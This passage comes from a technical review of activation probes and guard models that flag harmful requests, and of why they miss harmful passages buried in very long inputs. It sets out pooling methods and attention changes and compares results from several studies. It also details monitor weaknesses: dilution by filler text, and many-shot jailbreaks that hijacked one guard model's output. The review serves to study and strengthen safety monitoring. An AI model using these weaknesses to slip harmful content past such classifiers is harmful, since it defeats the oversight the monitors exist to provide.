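The rolling attention probe raised far fewer false alarms on long prompts than it would have if its errors were independent. The short attacks contain fewer than 10,000 tokens. If the short harmless prompts do too, the long harmless prompts are at least 90 times as long. With independent errors, the 0.7% false alarm rate on short prompts would then rise to at least 47% on long ones, but the actual rate was 1.2%. High scores seem to depend on particular kinds of content, so additional ordinary code adds little risk of a false alarm.

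This is encouraging for long code, but other documents may be harder. The same probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about computer security. At that rate, it would have a 50% chance of wrongly flagging a security manual with ten such passages if its errors on the passages were independent.

The number of heads can matter too. In the trained maximum, each head picks its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds the results:

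$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\; v_h\cdot y_j .$$

More heads can detect more kinds of evidence, but each one also adds a chance of a false alarm because it takes its highest value from anywhere in the input. When the number of heads was doubled to 20, false alarms on long prompts rose from 7.8% to 82.1%. The extra heads probably don't explain the whole increase, since doubling the chances of an error would have raised the rate to only about 15%. Results for maximum pooling also varied widely with the random starting point, so another training run might have given a very different figure.

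An automated search also produced a design that uses the maximum. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its test score. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The best one takes both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across all tokens. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. It had an advantage over the other designs, because the search used some long inputs to choose between candidates.

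### When the evidence is spread out

Taking the highest score can do worse when a label depends on the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a chatbot's answer could lead to serious harm. Unlike a request for an attack, such a conversation may contain no single sentence that identifies it. For example, a question about a dose of medicine may be high-stakes only because of details about the patient elsewhere in the conversation.

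They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and requests to use software tools. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and the maximum and rolling means generally did worse. The softmax probe in this study divides the token scores by a temperature of 5, then weights each score by the softmax of the results. A very low temperature would bring it close to a maximum, and a very high one close to a mean.

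McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to how many tokens each rule uses. The highest score reflects only the most alarming word or passage, while the other rules can add up weak evidence from the whole conversation. This fits the detection theory, in which a sum outperforms the maximum once enough tokens carry evidence.

The maximum score and rolling means nearly matched the best probes on one dataset of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may determine the stakes in these conversations. If the dataset was MTS Dialog, which has only 86 test examples, the near-tie may be a coincidence.

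The training method may also put the maximum at a disadvantage. A probe trained with a maximum learns only from the highest-scoring token in each example, while a probe trained with a mean learns from every token. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate how well the maximum summarises a text from how well a probe trains with it.

Kramár and colleagues also found no advantage for the maximum when training and test texts came from the same source. On nine other classification tasks, such as judging whether a statement is true or which topic a news article covers, the median AUROC was 0.983 for an attention probe and 0.979 with a maximum or rolling window. The maximum helped when test inputs were much longer than the training texts and only a tiny part of each input was harmful.

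### False statements in longer answers

Fujikawa and Sato tested a detector on a task closer to rare-token detection. The detector has to recognise that an answer is wrong even when its only error is one false name or date. It turns each token's activation into 256 learned features, then takes the highest value of each feature across the answer and scores the resulting vector. The highest values of different features can come from different tokens, so the score can combine evidence from several parts of the answer.

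They compared it with a detector that averages the same kind of features. Across three language models and four sets of questions with short answers, the maximum did better in all 12 cases, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points for each model (where 100 points is perfect). They then tested longer answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens:

| Model that wrote the answers | Average length in tokens | Lead of the maximum, 256-token limit | Lead of the maximum, 1,024-token limit |
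|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 188 and 391 | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 237 and 922 | 8.1 points | 12.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 241 and 983 | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |

The maximum's lead grew in the two models whose answers became about four times as long and shrank slightly in the one whose answers only doubled. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The prompts and the share of false answers both differed between the two limits. For Llama 3.3 70B, only 35 of the 981 long training answers contained a false statement. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, labelled the long answers using only its own knowledge. Fujikawa and Sato write that length alone cannot explain the changes.

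A higher AUROC also doesn't rule out more false alarms on long answers at a threshold chosen for short ones.

The learned features were essential. When Fujikawa and Sato used raw activations instead, the maximum did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 short-answer cases. On one set of trivia questions, computing the features before pooling raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937 but barely changed the mean's. A single number in a raw activation often has no clear meaning, so its highest value across the text may not be evidence of anything.

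They also give a mathematical reason why averaging can make rare signals harder to learn. Training adjusts a network in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the output. If $s$ of $T$ tokens carry a signal and all the others have feature values of exactly zero, the squared size of the gradient is larger for the maximum by a factor of at least

$$c\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2,$$

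where $c$ is a constant that depends on the features. For 40 signal tokens among 32,040, the squared ratio is about 640,000. Averaging therefore hides the signal in training as well as in use. But the assumption that filler has no effect also removes the main weakness of the maximum, because such filler could never cause a false alarm.

### Training a probe for its highest score

A monitor that checks an answer while the chatbot writes it often uses a maximum implicitly. If it stops the answer as soon as any score exceeds the threshold, its verdict depends only on the highest score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for this kind of monitoring on activations from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

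Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. This is a problem when two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences but only one later turns to chemical weapons. A loss that treats all positions equally then pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the scores over the last $M$ tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$, and they gave positions with high smoothed scores more weight in the loss:

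$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}} .$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss at one position, and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1. If an exchange has 1,000 positions, of which 20 score +4 and the rest −3, the 20 high positions get 96% of the weight instead of the 2% they would get in a plain average. The probe can then score the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, a high score also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

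The researchers tested each change on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Claude's safeguards. They set every probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones.

They also trained directly on the highest score so far, which matches how the monitor works in use. This did worse than the weighted loss, even when they introduced the maximum gradually. They suggest that learning from only the top-scoring position can make training difficult. The weighted loss avoids this by letting several high-scoring positions contribute.

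These tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about million-token inputs. The weighting could itself suffer from dispersion on much longer training examples. If the 20 high positions were among a million others that score −3, they would get only 2% of the weight. Halving the temperature would bring their share back to 96%.

The probe's false alarms do less harm if another classifier checks them. In the complete system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged only 0.05% based on the combined scores. A second classifier can compensate for a moderate number of false alarms. But the 20-head maximum from the Gemini experiment would pass on 82% of the long harmless prompts, which take the most compute to check, so using it as the first stage would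 save little.

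## Short training texts and other explanations

The attention probe that missed 88% of the attacks in Gemini's million-token prompts was trained only on short prompts. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on both short and long prompts, it missed 1.3%. This is the best evidence for a simpler explanation of the misses, which is that the architecture can detect a rare signal in a long input, but developers don't train it to.

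### The attention probe with long training

Kramár and colleagues give one description of the architecture for both versions of the probe, so the version trained on long texts still averages over every token in the prompt, without a window or maximum to keep the filler from diluting the signal.

Long training did little harm to the other results (all figures in percent):

| Error | Trained on short prompts | Trained on long prompts too |
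|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.0 | 1.2 |

However, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. The finished probe is no more expensive to run. The extra cost matters most to developers who train many probes, as Kramár and colleagues did when their automated search tried about 2,500 designs. Their rolling attention probe, trained only on short prompts, had an only slightly higher weighted error across all the tests (2.6%, compared with 2.4% for the probe trained on long prompts).

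The comparison is not entirely equal, because the long-trained probe was trained with smaller batches and fewer passes through the data. Kramár and colleagues don't describe the long prompts used to train it. If those prompts were built like the test prompts, with a request attached to code repositories, the probe may do worse on other kinds of long document.

The test prompts probably differed too. The long-trained probe's error rates on long prompts don't correspond to whole numbers of errors out of the 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts used for the other probes. Its exact miss rate, 1.34%, would fit 23 misses out of 1,718, the number of long attacks in the test set before the researchers removed requests that also appeared in the training data. Other totals fit as well, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, about four-fifths of the requests also appeared in the training data.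 But even if all 23 misses came from the other fifth, the miss rate there would be about 7%, still far below 88%.

### What long training can change

The dispersion formula suggests how training could make such a difference. Suppose that a request has 40 tokens. A head needs a score gap of about 5.5 to give the request half of the attention weight in a 10,000-token prompt, which is about the length of the longest short attacks. In a 900,000-token prompt, it needs a gap of 10. Training on short prompts does little to widen the gap beyond 5.5, and with that gap the request would get only about 1% of the weight in the long prompt. Long training examples keep producing errors until the gap is wide enough or the probe learns to work with less weight.

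The result refutes the claim that dispersion makes failure unavoidable at a million tokens, but dispersion could still be how a probe trained on short texts fails. Training on short texts can explain why the gap is too small, and dispersion can explain why a small gap causes misses in long prompts. The probe trained on short texts succeeded when it used a maximum, though with many false alarms, which suggests that individual tokens still carried the evidence and averaging hid it.

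Some of the improvement may also come from a better threshold, since the one used for the probe trained on short texts may have been too high for long prompts. Each probe's AUROC on long prompts would settle this, but the published comparison gives only error rates at one threshold.

A probe also has an easier task than a guard model, which has to carry the evidence through many layers. The probe reads activations from Gemini, which can already process a million tokens, and only has to learn the final pooling step.

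Gemini itself shows that a full language model can classify such inputs. Kramár and colleagues gave three versions the same detection prompt:

| Model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |

Pro and Flash did no worse on the long attacks, while Flash Lite missed more than half of them. The short and long attacks use different requests, so small differences between the columns mean little. Gemini's attention mechanism may also differ from standard attention. Still, two of the three models classified inputs near a million tokens about as well as short ones, without being specially trained as safety classifiers.

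### Why some guard models hold up better

If short training texts cause the misses, guard models trained on longer texts should lose less recall. Chen and colleagues list the size and base model of each guard model in their benchmark, but not the length of its training texts. The guard models' own papers provide some of this information.

*WildGuard* (2024) gives a maximum training length of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,200 English words, and *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,300 words. Each model performed fairly well below its limit and much worse above it. WildGuard's recall fell from 76% at 1,024 words to 14% at 4,096, while PolyGuard's fell little until inputs exceeded 4,096 words.

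This pattern fits the short-training explanation, but few of WildGuard's or PolyGuard's training examples are likely to have come near the maximum length. In WildGuard's test data, prompts average 75 words and answers 272, and its training texts are probably similar. Of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are versions of WildGuard's data in 17 languages, and the rest are real chatbot conversations. Kumar and colleagues attribute some of PolyGuard's results to "longer samples", but they are comparing those samples with benchmarks of very short prompts.

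The two guard models also have different base models, Mistral for WildGuard and Qwen2.5 for PolyGuard. On short text, this choice hardly matters. When the WildGuard researchers trained six base models on the same data, their F1 scores for harmful prompts (a measure that combines precision and recall) ranged only from 88.2 to 89.5. On longer inputs, the choice may matter a great deal. Using Chen and colleagues' figures, these are the points of recall that guard models lost between 256 and 4,096 words:

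| Base model | Guard models and their losses |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 | PolyGuard 4.9, Qwen3Guard-Gen 7.9, YuFeng-XGuard 12.9, Qwen3Guard-Stream 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | GuardReasoner 25.0, Llama Guard 3 40.3, NemotronGuard V3 41.1, NemotronGuard V2 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma 34.7 |
| Mistral | WildGuard 72.6 |

The Qwen3Guard figures are for the strict setting. Every guard model based on Qwen lost less than every one based on Llama 3.1, even in the loose setting, where both Qwen3Guard models lost about 17 points. Context window size can't explain this, because Llama 3.1's window is at least as long as those of the Qwen models. But the developers also used different safety data, so we can't conclude from the table that the base model caused the difference. Losses also varied among the four Llama models, which shows that later training matters too.

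The training method may also matter. Kumar and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. This might preserve more of the base model's ability to handle long text. However, NemotronGuard V2 also uses LoRA, and it lost more recall than any other Llama 3.1 model in the table.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost the least and ShieldGemma collapsed, but this comparison lacks the safety training lengths of both. Training lengths can therefore be compared directly only between WildGuard and PolyGuard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the base model of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, cites YaRN, attention sinks and a variant of softmax called "off by one". This variant adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can give every token little weight. It would not by itself prevent dispersion, because the extra 1 lowers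 the signal's weight as well as the filler's.

Short training texts might damage the base model's existing ability to handle long inputs. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) compared ways of preparing a general language model for long inputs. Fine-tuning on instructions of at most 4,000 tokens gave worse results on long inputs than adjusting the base of the rotary encoding without any training. Above 128,000 tokens, the model did best when its training inputs were longer than the test inputs. For example, in tests at 256,000 tokens, a training length of 512,000 worked better than 256,000. A guard model might likewise need training examples longer than the longest documents it will check.

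### Classifiers trained on varied lengths

Chen and colleagues tested only remedies that need no retraining, so their benchmark does not show how a guard model would perform after training on padded inputs. Studies of other classifiers offer some indirect evidence. Ronchetti's detector, for example, recovered most of its accuracy on long prompts when its reference prompts were also long.

*Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) describes a system that detects AI-written text with several classifiers, each trained for a different maximum length. For each new document, the system uses the classifier with the closest length. The researchers found that a classifier could improve when its training included some documents of other lengths, such as 256-token documents for a 512-token classifier. This supports training on varied lengths, but it provides little evidence about finding one harmful sentence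 in a long document, because signs of AI writing appear throughout a text and short documents are harder to classify than long ones.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes training data that is closer to this problem. The researchers inserted a medical fact, such as a patient's dose of morphine, at the start, middle or end of a French clinical document of 512 to 8,192 tokens. The classifier had to decide whether a given fact was present. Negative examples used the same sentence pattern with different details, so the classifier couldn't succeed by noticing a sentence that looked out of place. Training data for a guard model could also pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one.

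The researchers trained only a small network on top of a frozen encoder, so training could not teach the encoder to carry the fact to its special token. They also made only 1,500 examples and kept 15% of them for testing. If they divided the test examples evenly among the combinations of length and position, each combination has about 15, so a single error changes its accuracy by almost 7 points.

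Training on longer texts can't help a classifier that truncates them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates 14 detectors of prompt injections. Ten have a window of 512 tokens, and the longest window is 2,048. With one exception, the researchers followed each detector's documentation, which meant truncating long inputs for all but four detectors. The exception was a detector whose documented method truncates the whole formatted prompt, including the marker at the end that prompts the model to answer. The researchers truncated only the text for this detector, because without the marker the model could fail even if the harmful passage remained.

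### Filler that changes how a passage reads

The filler's meaning can also affect the verdict. Chen and colleagues placed each passage in random chunks of Wikipedia text and in the chunks most similar to the passage, keeping length and position the same. If filler mattered only because it competes for attention, related text should do more harm than random text, since its tokens are more likely to score close to the signal.

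Recall was higher with related filler than with unrelated filler at all eight lengths, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. The gap was largest at 1,024 and 2,048 words and was two to three times as large for chatbot answers as for prompts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only exception among the 15 configurations. Chen and colleagues call this a priming effect, in which text on the same topic keeps the model sensitive to the risk.

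Another possibility is that related filler pushes the verdict less strongly towards "safe" than random filler does. Suppose that the verdict depends on a weighted average, and that a harmful passage scores +10 and gets 10% of the weight. If random filler scores −1.2, the total is −0.08 and the model answers "safe". If related filler scores −1.0, the total is +0.1 and the model answers "unsafe", although the passage gets the same weight. This effect could also cause more false alarms. The published comparison covers only harmful passages, so it cannot show whether related filler helps the model distinguish harmful from harmless text or only makes it answer "unsafe" more often.

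The effect is small compared with the 50 points lost between the shortest and longest inputs. But it may combine two larger effects that partly cancel. Related text may take more attention from the passage while also making the classifier more likely to answer "unsafe".

Context can change what a passage means to a human reader too. A request for poison means something different in an email than in a crime novel. The benchmark keeps the label each passage had on its own, so a few of the "misses" could be reasonable readings of the whole text. This is less likely when the filler is random encyclopedia articles that don't refer to the passage.

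Filler can also disrupt a guard model's output. Chen and colleagues tested their models on many-shot jailbreaks, which put a long series of harmful example exchanges before the real request. YuFeng-XGuard caught only 10.6% of these attacks, mainly because 88.1% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. The researchers say the examples had hijacked the model, and it had not simply judged the requests safe.

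### When length hurts after the model finds the text

A model can also find the relevant text and still fail to use it, as the copying test in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* showed. In another task, Llama 3 had to add up three of 50 listed numbers. With about 7,000 tokens of essays between the numbers and the question, it lost more than half of its accuracy, while its copying score fell by only 8%.

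Accuracy also fell on every task when the researchers blocked attention to the filler (all figures in percent):

| Task | Llama 3, no filler | Llama 3, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Maths word problems | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
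| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dispersion over the filler cannot cause these losses, because the filler gets no attention. With rotary encoding, which both models use, the blocked input differs from the short one only in the unfamiliar 30,000-position gap between the evidence and the question. The experiment therefore measures the effect of that gap, and the title's claim that length alone does the harm is too strong.

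Another test avoided a gap between the evidence and the question by putting the filler before the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama 3 and 17 for Mistral. In this test, however, the models could attend to the blanks, and a long run of blanks is itself unusual input. In the earlier multiple-choice test, blank padding did far more harm than ordinary text of the same length. Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of length.

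Larger models did better in some cases. With up to 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o made no errors on the addition task and lost at most 8.5 points on the others. The researchers link the losses to a bias, acquired in training, towards certain positions. If they are right, their explanation is partly another form of the short-training one, since a model can learn to use distant evidence only from examples where the evidence is distant.

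These tasks are also harder than safety classification in one respect, because a model has to calculate or write code with the evidence, whereas a guard model only has to recognise that a passage is harmful. The closest result from guard models is that they lost recall on repeated harmful passages, even though the measured attention to harmful text did not fall.

A model can recover much of the lost accuracy by copying out the relevant text and then solving the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. A guard model could similarly quote the most suspicious passage and classify it separately. That would help only if the model can pick out the right passage, and unlike the maths problems, a safety check doesn't come with a question that indicates what to look for.

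## Changes to attention that keep weight on rare tokens

Instead of training on longer texts, a developer can change the attention step so that signal tokens keep their weight as filler accumulates. Researchers have tried at least five ways of doing this, mostly on retrieval tasks, where a question indicates what to look for:

| Change | What it does | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-length scaling | Multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of length | Retrieval and a toy classification task |
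| Sparse attention | Gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero | Retrieval and toy tasks, in small models |
| Added sink | Adds a constant to the softmax denominator | Retrieval |
| Shortlisting | Hides all but the highest-scoring documents from later layers | Retrieval |
| Head sharpening | Multiplies the scores in selected heads by a constant | Guard models |

### Log-length scaling

Log-length scaling widens the score gap as the input grows, to offset the growing softmax denominator. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplied every score by $s\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to and $s$ is a number that each head learns in training. A gap of $D$ between one signal token and equal filler then becomes $sD\ln n$. Since $e^{sD\ln n}=n^{sD}$, the signal's weight is

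$$a=\frac{n^{sD}}{n^{sD}+n-1}\approx\frac{1}{1+n^{1-sD}} .$$

If $sD$ is greater than 1, the exponent $1-sD$ is negative and the weight rises towards 1 as the input grows. If $sD$ is less than 1, the weight still shrinks towards zero. The gap therefore has to exceed $1/s$, whatever the length. For $s=0.43$, a value from Nakanishi's examples, that is about 2.3:

| Input length | Standard softmax, gap of 8 | Scaled, gap of 3 | Scaled, gap of 2 |
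|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 32,768 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

At 512 tokens the multiplier is about 2.7, so a gap of 3 works like a gap of 8 in standard attention. The multiplier rises to 4.5 at 32,768 tokens.

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a network that learned a separate multiplier for every length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. The gap-counting theory also gives a logarithmic law when the distance between the signal and the filler stays constant.

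The main test used networks with 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each had to recall a seven-digit number that a sentence somewhere in the input linked to a city. The network with standard softmax failed beyond short inputs, while the network with scaling still retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. In inputs of 8,000 tokens, even the standard network's heads that attended most to the number gave it almost no weight.

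This comparison may exaggerate the benefit. To handle longer inputs, Nakanishi raised the base of the rotary encoding 50-fold without further training, which made the standard network worse at predicting text even at short lengths. The change harmed the networks with scaling much less, so some of their lead may come from this difference.

The developer of an existing guard model would have to add the scaling to a finished model, which worked less well than training with it from the start. Nakanishi swapped the scaling in after pretraining, with $s$ set so that the multiplier averaged 1 over the training lengths. Retrieval improved over standard softmax but stayed far below that of the network trained with scaling throughout, and text prediction on short inputs got worse. Making the swap for the last eighth of pretraining reversed most of the decline in text prediction but improved retrieval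 only slightly more.

For classification, the evidence is Chiang and Cholak's toy task, in which scaling gave perfect accuracy but the signal always came first.

### Scaling needs suitable position encodings

Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, tested scaling with several position encodings. They trained networks of 162 million parameters on 4,000-token inputs, fine-tuned them briefly on finding three city numbers in web text, and then lengthened the text. At 4,000 tokens, every version found about 96% of the numbers. On longer inputs, the percentages were:

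| Position encoding | 16,000 tokens, unscaled | 16,000 tokens, scaled | 64,000 tokens, unscaled | 64,000 tokens, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Rotary with NTK-aware scaling | 21.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Rotary without the slowest rotations | 25.0 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 93.9 |

Neither change was enough by itself. Removing the slowest rotations keeps unfamiliar angles from distorting the scores, and log-length scaling keeps the weight on the tokens that score highest. If distance has lowered the signal's score below the filler's, a larger multiplier does not help. Most current guard models use rotary encoding with all its rotations, so scaling alone might do little for them on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

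The hybrid model from *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, which Chen and colleagues released in January 2026, uses a similar combination. Its attention layers have no position encoding, and at test time they multiply the scores by

$$s_t=\log_a(t+a),$$

where $t$ is the token's position. The factor is 1 at the start of the text and grows slowly from there. The researchers chose $a$ after training, by how well the model predicted a set of documents. In three needle tests at 256,000 tokens, a model with about two billion parameters scored 99.8%, 86.2% and 48.8%. The Qwen3 model from which they built it scored between 17% and 19%, even with YaRN.

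The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show how much the scaling contributed. The position encoding clearly mattered, because putting rotary encoding back into the attention layers lowered the average needle score at 128,000 tokens from 79.9% to 19.7%.

Log-length scaling also has a cost. Anson and colleagues found that a scaled head gives less and less weight to the most recent 100 tokens as the input grows. A guard model probably needs some of that weight, because the end of its input contains formatting that tells it to give a verdict. Their alternative changes each score $z$ according to the token's distance $t$:

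$$z' = z\sqrt{1+2\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{t}{10}\Big)}-2\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{t}{10}\Big).$$

Nearby tokens keep almost the same score. At a distance of 10,000, the formula multiplies the score by 3.8 and subtracts 13.8, so a score of 8 becomes 17 while a score of 2 becomes about −6. A distant token that matches strongly can still get attention, but thousands of weak distant matches no longer add up to a large share of it. This version found 96.9% of the numbers at 64,000 tokens and predicted long text slightly better than log-length scaling.

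### Attention that can give filler zero weight

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced softmax with entmax, which can give a token no weight at all. In the version they used most, the weight of a token with score $z_j$ is

$$a_j=\Big[\max\Big(0,\;\frac{z_j}{2}-c\Big)\Big]^2,$$

with the cutoff $c$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose that only the signal token has any weight. Its weight must then be 1, which gives $c=z_{\text{signal}}/2-1$, and a filler token gets exactly zero if it scores at least 2 below the signal. A gap of 2 is therefore enough to give the signal all the weight among any number of equal filler tokens. Softmax needs a gap of 10.4 to give it half the weight among 32,768 tokens.

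Vasylenko and colleagues also proved that adding a token with a low enough score leaves all the other weights unchanged.

The cutoff can also remove the signal. If a filler token scores at least 2 higher than a signal token, the signal token gets zero weight in that head. The head then passes on nothing from the token and provides no gradient for increasing that weight. Softmax would leave a small weight, which training could increase, and later layers could still amplify the token's contribution.

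Entmax is more likely to give a rare signal no weight in longer inputs. In the earlier example, filler scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the signal scores 8 above their average. At 32,768 tokens, softmax gives the signal 1.2% of the weight and entmax gives it roughly a fifth. At a million tokens, softmax gives it 0.04%, while entmax usually gives it nothing.

To control the cutoff, Vasylenko and colleagues combined entmax with a form of log-length scaling, which multiplies the scores by $\delta+\beta(\ln n)^{\gamma}$. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the text. A positive $\gamma$ sharpens attention as the input grows, while a negative one softens it, so the cutoff removes fewer tokens.

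They trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token inputs and gave them two needle tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Attention | Easier test, 8,000 tokens | Easier test, 16,000 tokens | Harder test, 4,000 tokens | Harder test, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 11.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Softmax with log-length scaling | 92.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
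| Entmax | 21.6 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 99.8 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

Entmax alone was hardly better than softmax on the longest inputs, so being able to ignore filler completely is not enough. Most of the improvement on the easier test came with scaling, and combining entmax with scaling did best on both tests. Even so, the combination missed three-quarters of the needles in the harder test when inputs were only four times as long as those in training.

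The methods ranked similarly on a toy task, in which small networks learned to look up values by their keys in sequences of 64 tokens. On sequences about 1,000 times as long, accuracy was 95.3% with entmax and learned scaling, 26.7% with scaled softmax, 9.3% with entmax alone and 3.0% with softmax. Accuracy with a simpler kind of sparse attention, which always keeps the 32 highest-scoring tokens, fell to 6.2% at only four times the training length.

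Half of the heads in these models had no position encoding, and the other half subtracted a penalty that grows with distance. Under softmax, the penalty only reduces a distant token's weight, but under entmax it can push the token below the cutoff, where its weight is zero. Only heads without the penalty can therefore reliably attend to a harmful request at the start of a long document.

### Why an added sink does not help

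An added sink is a more general form of the "off by one" softmax in the model behind GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, with a constant $e^b$ in place of the extra 1. If the filler tokens have a score of 0 and the sink has a score of $b$, the weight of one signal token is

$$a=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+(n-1)+e^{b}} .$$

The constant lowers the signal's and the filler's weights by the same factor, so it does not help the signal compete.

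A constant sink also becomes less effective as the input grows. With $b=8$ and no signal present, it receives 85% of the attention among 512 filler tokens but only 8% among 32,768. It therefore does little to suppress a head's output on long inputs, where filler is most harmful.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tested a sink that avoids the second problem. The researchers retrained their retrieval model with a sink in every layer and let the sink's score rise with the simulated number of documents. With 10,000 web search documents, the model's first choice was right for 2.5% of questions, compared with 0.2% without the change. The sinks were switched off during this test, so the 2.5% reflects only their effect on training. Switching them on raised it to 2.8%.

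Sinks may still be useful in other ways. For example, a head that passes on less irrelevant content could leave cleaner activations for later layers.

### Shortlisting documents inside the model

The same researchers also tried reducing the number of competing tokens. Their model processes the documents and the question as usual until layer 16, where each head scores every document by its highest-scoring token. The model adds up these scores across heads, and in later layers the question can attend only to the 256 documents with the highest totals. With 10,000 documents of similar length, this removes about 97% of the filler and lowers the gap the signal needs by about 3.7.

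The shortlist contained the right document for 96.2% of the MS MARCO web search questions. A shortlist of only 32 documents would have contained it for 83.8%. The model therefore usually ranked the right document near the top at layer 16, even though the unmodified version almost never gave the right answer.

With the shortlist, the model's first choice was right for 18.8% of questions, and one of its top five choices was right for 47.5%. Nearly all the remaining errors therefore happened when the model chose among the 256 shortlisted documents, which probably included many misleading ones.

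The table compares the changes on the largest collection in each of three datasets. The figures are percentages of correct first choices:

| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sink | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Log-length scaling | 16.5 | 30.3 | 56.8 |
| Shortlisting | 18.8 | 34.6 | 78.5 |
| Scaling and shortlisting | 20.5 | 34.3 | 72.5 |
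| Separate search model | 20.2 | 39.6 | 79.5 |

Each percentage comes from 400 questions, so the small differences on MS MARCO could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, shortlisting is clearly better than scaling. It also needed no retraining, whereas the scaled model needed separate training. Combining the two changes beat shortlisting alone only on MS MARCO, so they seem to fix mostly the same errors.

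Scaling did not keep attention on the right document for most questions. In the six heads that carry the retrieval signal, the right document's median share of attention fell from 91.5% with 500 documents to 1.9% with 10,000, compared with 0.2% at 10,000 without scaling. From 500 to 10,000 documents, scaling raised the right document's highest score by 7.1, but the combined score of all the other documents (the logarithm of their total in the softmax) rose by 12.6. The larger multiplier also raised the scores of misleading documents.

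With 10,000 documents, the scaled model got more than 80% of the questions wrong, so the median question is one that it got wrong. Attention may have declined much less for the questions it got right.

Another test in the same paper is closer to detecting a rare passage. Each document is a short biography that lists dozens of things a person likes, and each question asks who likes a particular thing, such as Joshua trees. Two biographies match each question, and naming either person counts as correct. With 10,000 biographies, or about 1.7 million tokens, the model with both scaling and shortlisting was right 13.5% of the time. With scaling alone it was right 1.3% of the time, and the unmodified model was almost never right.

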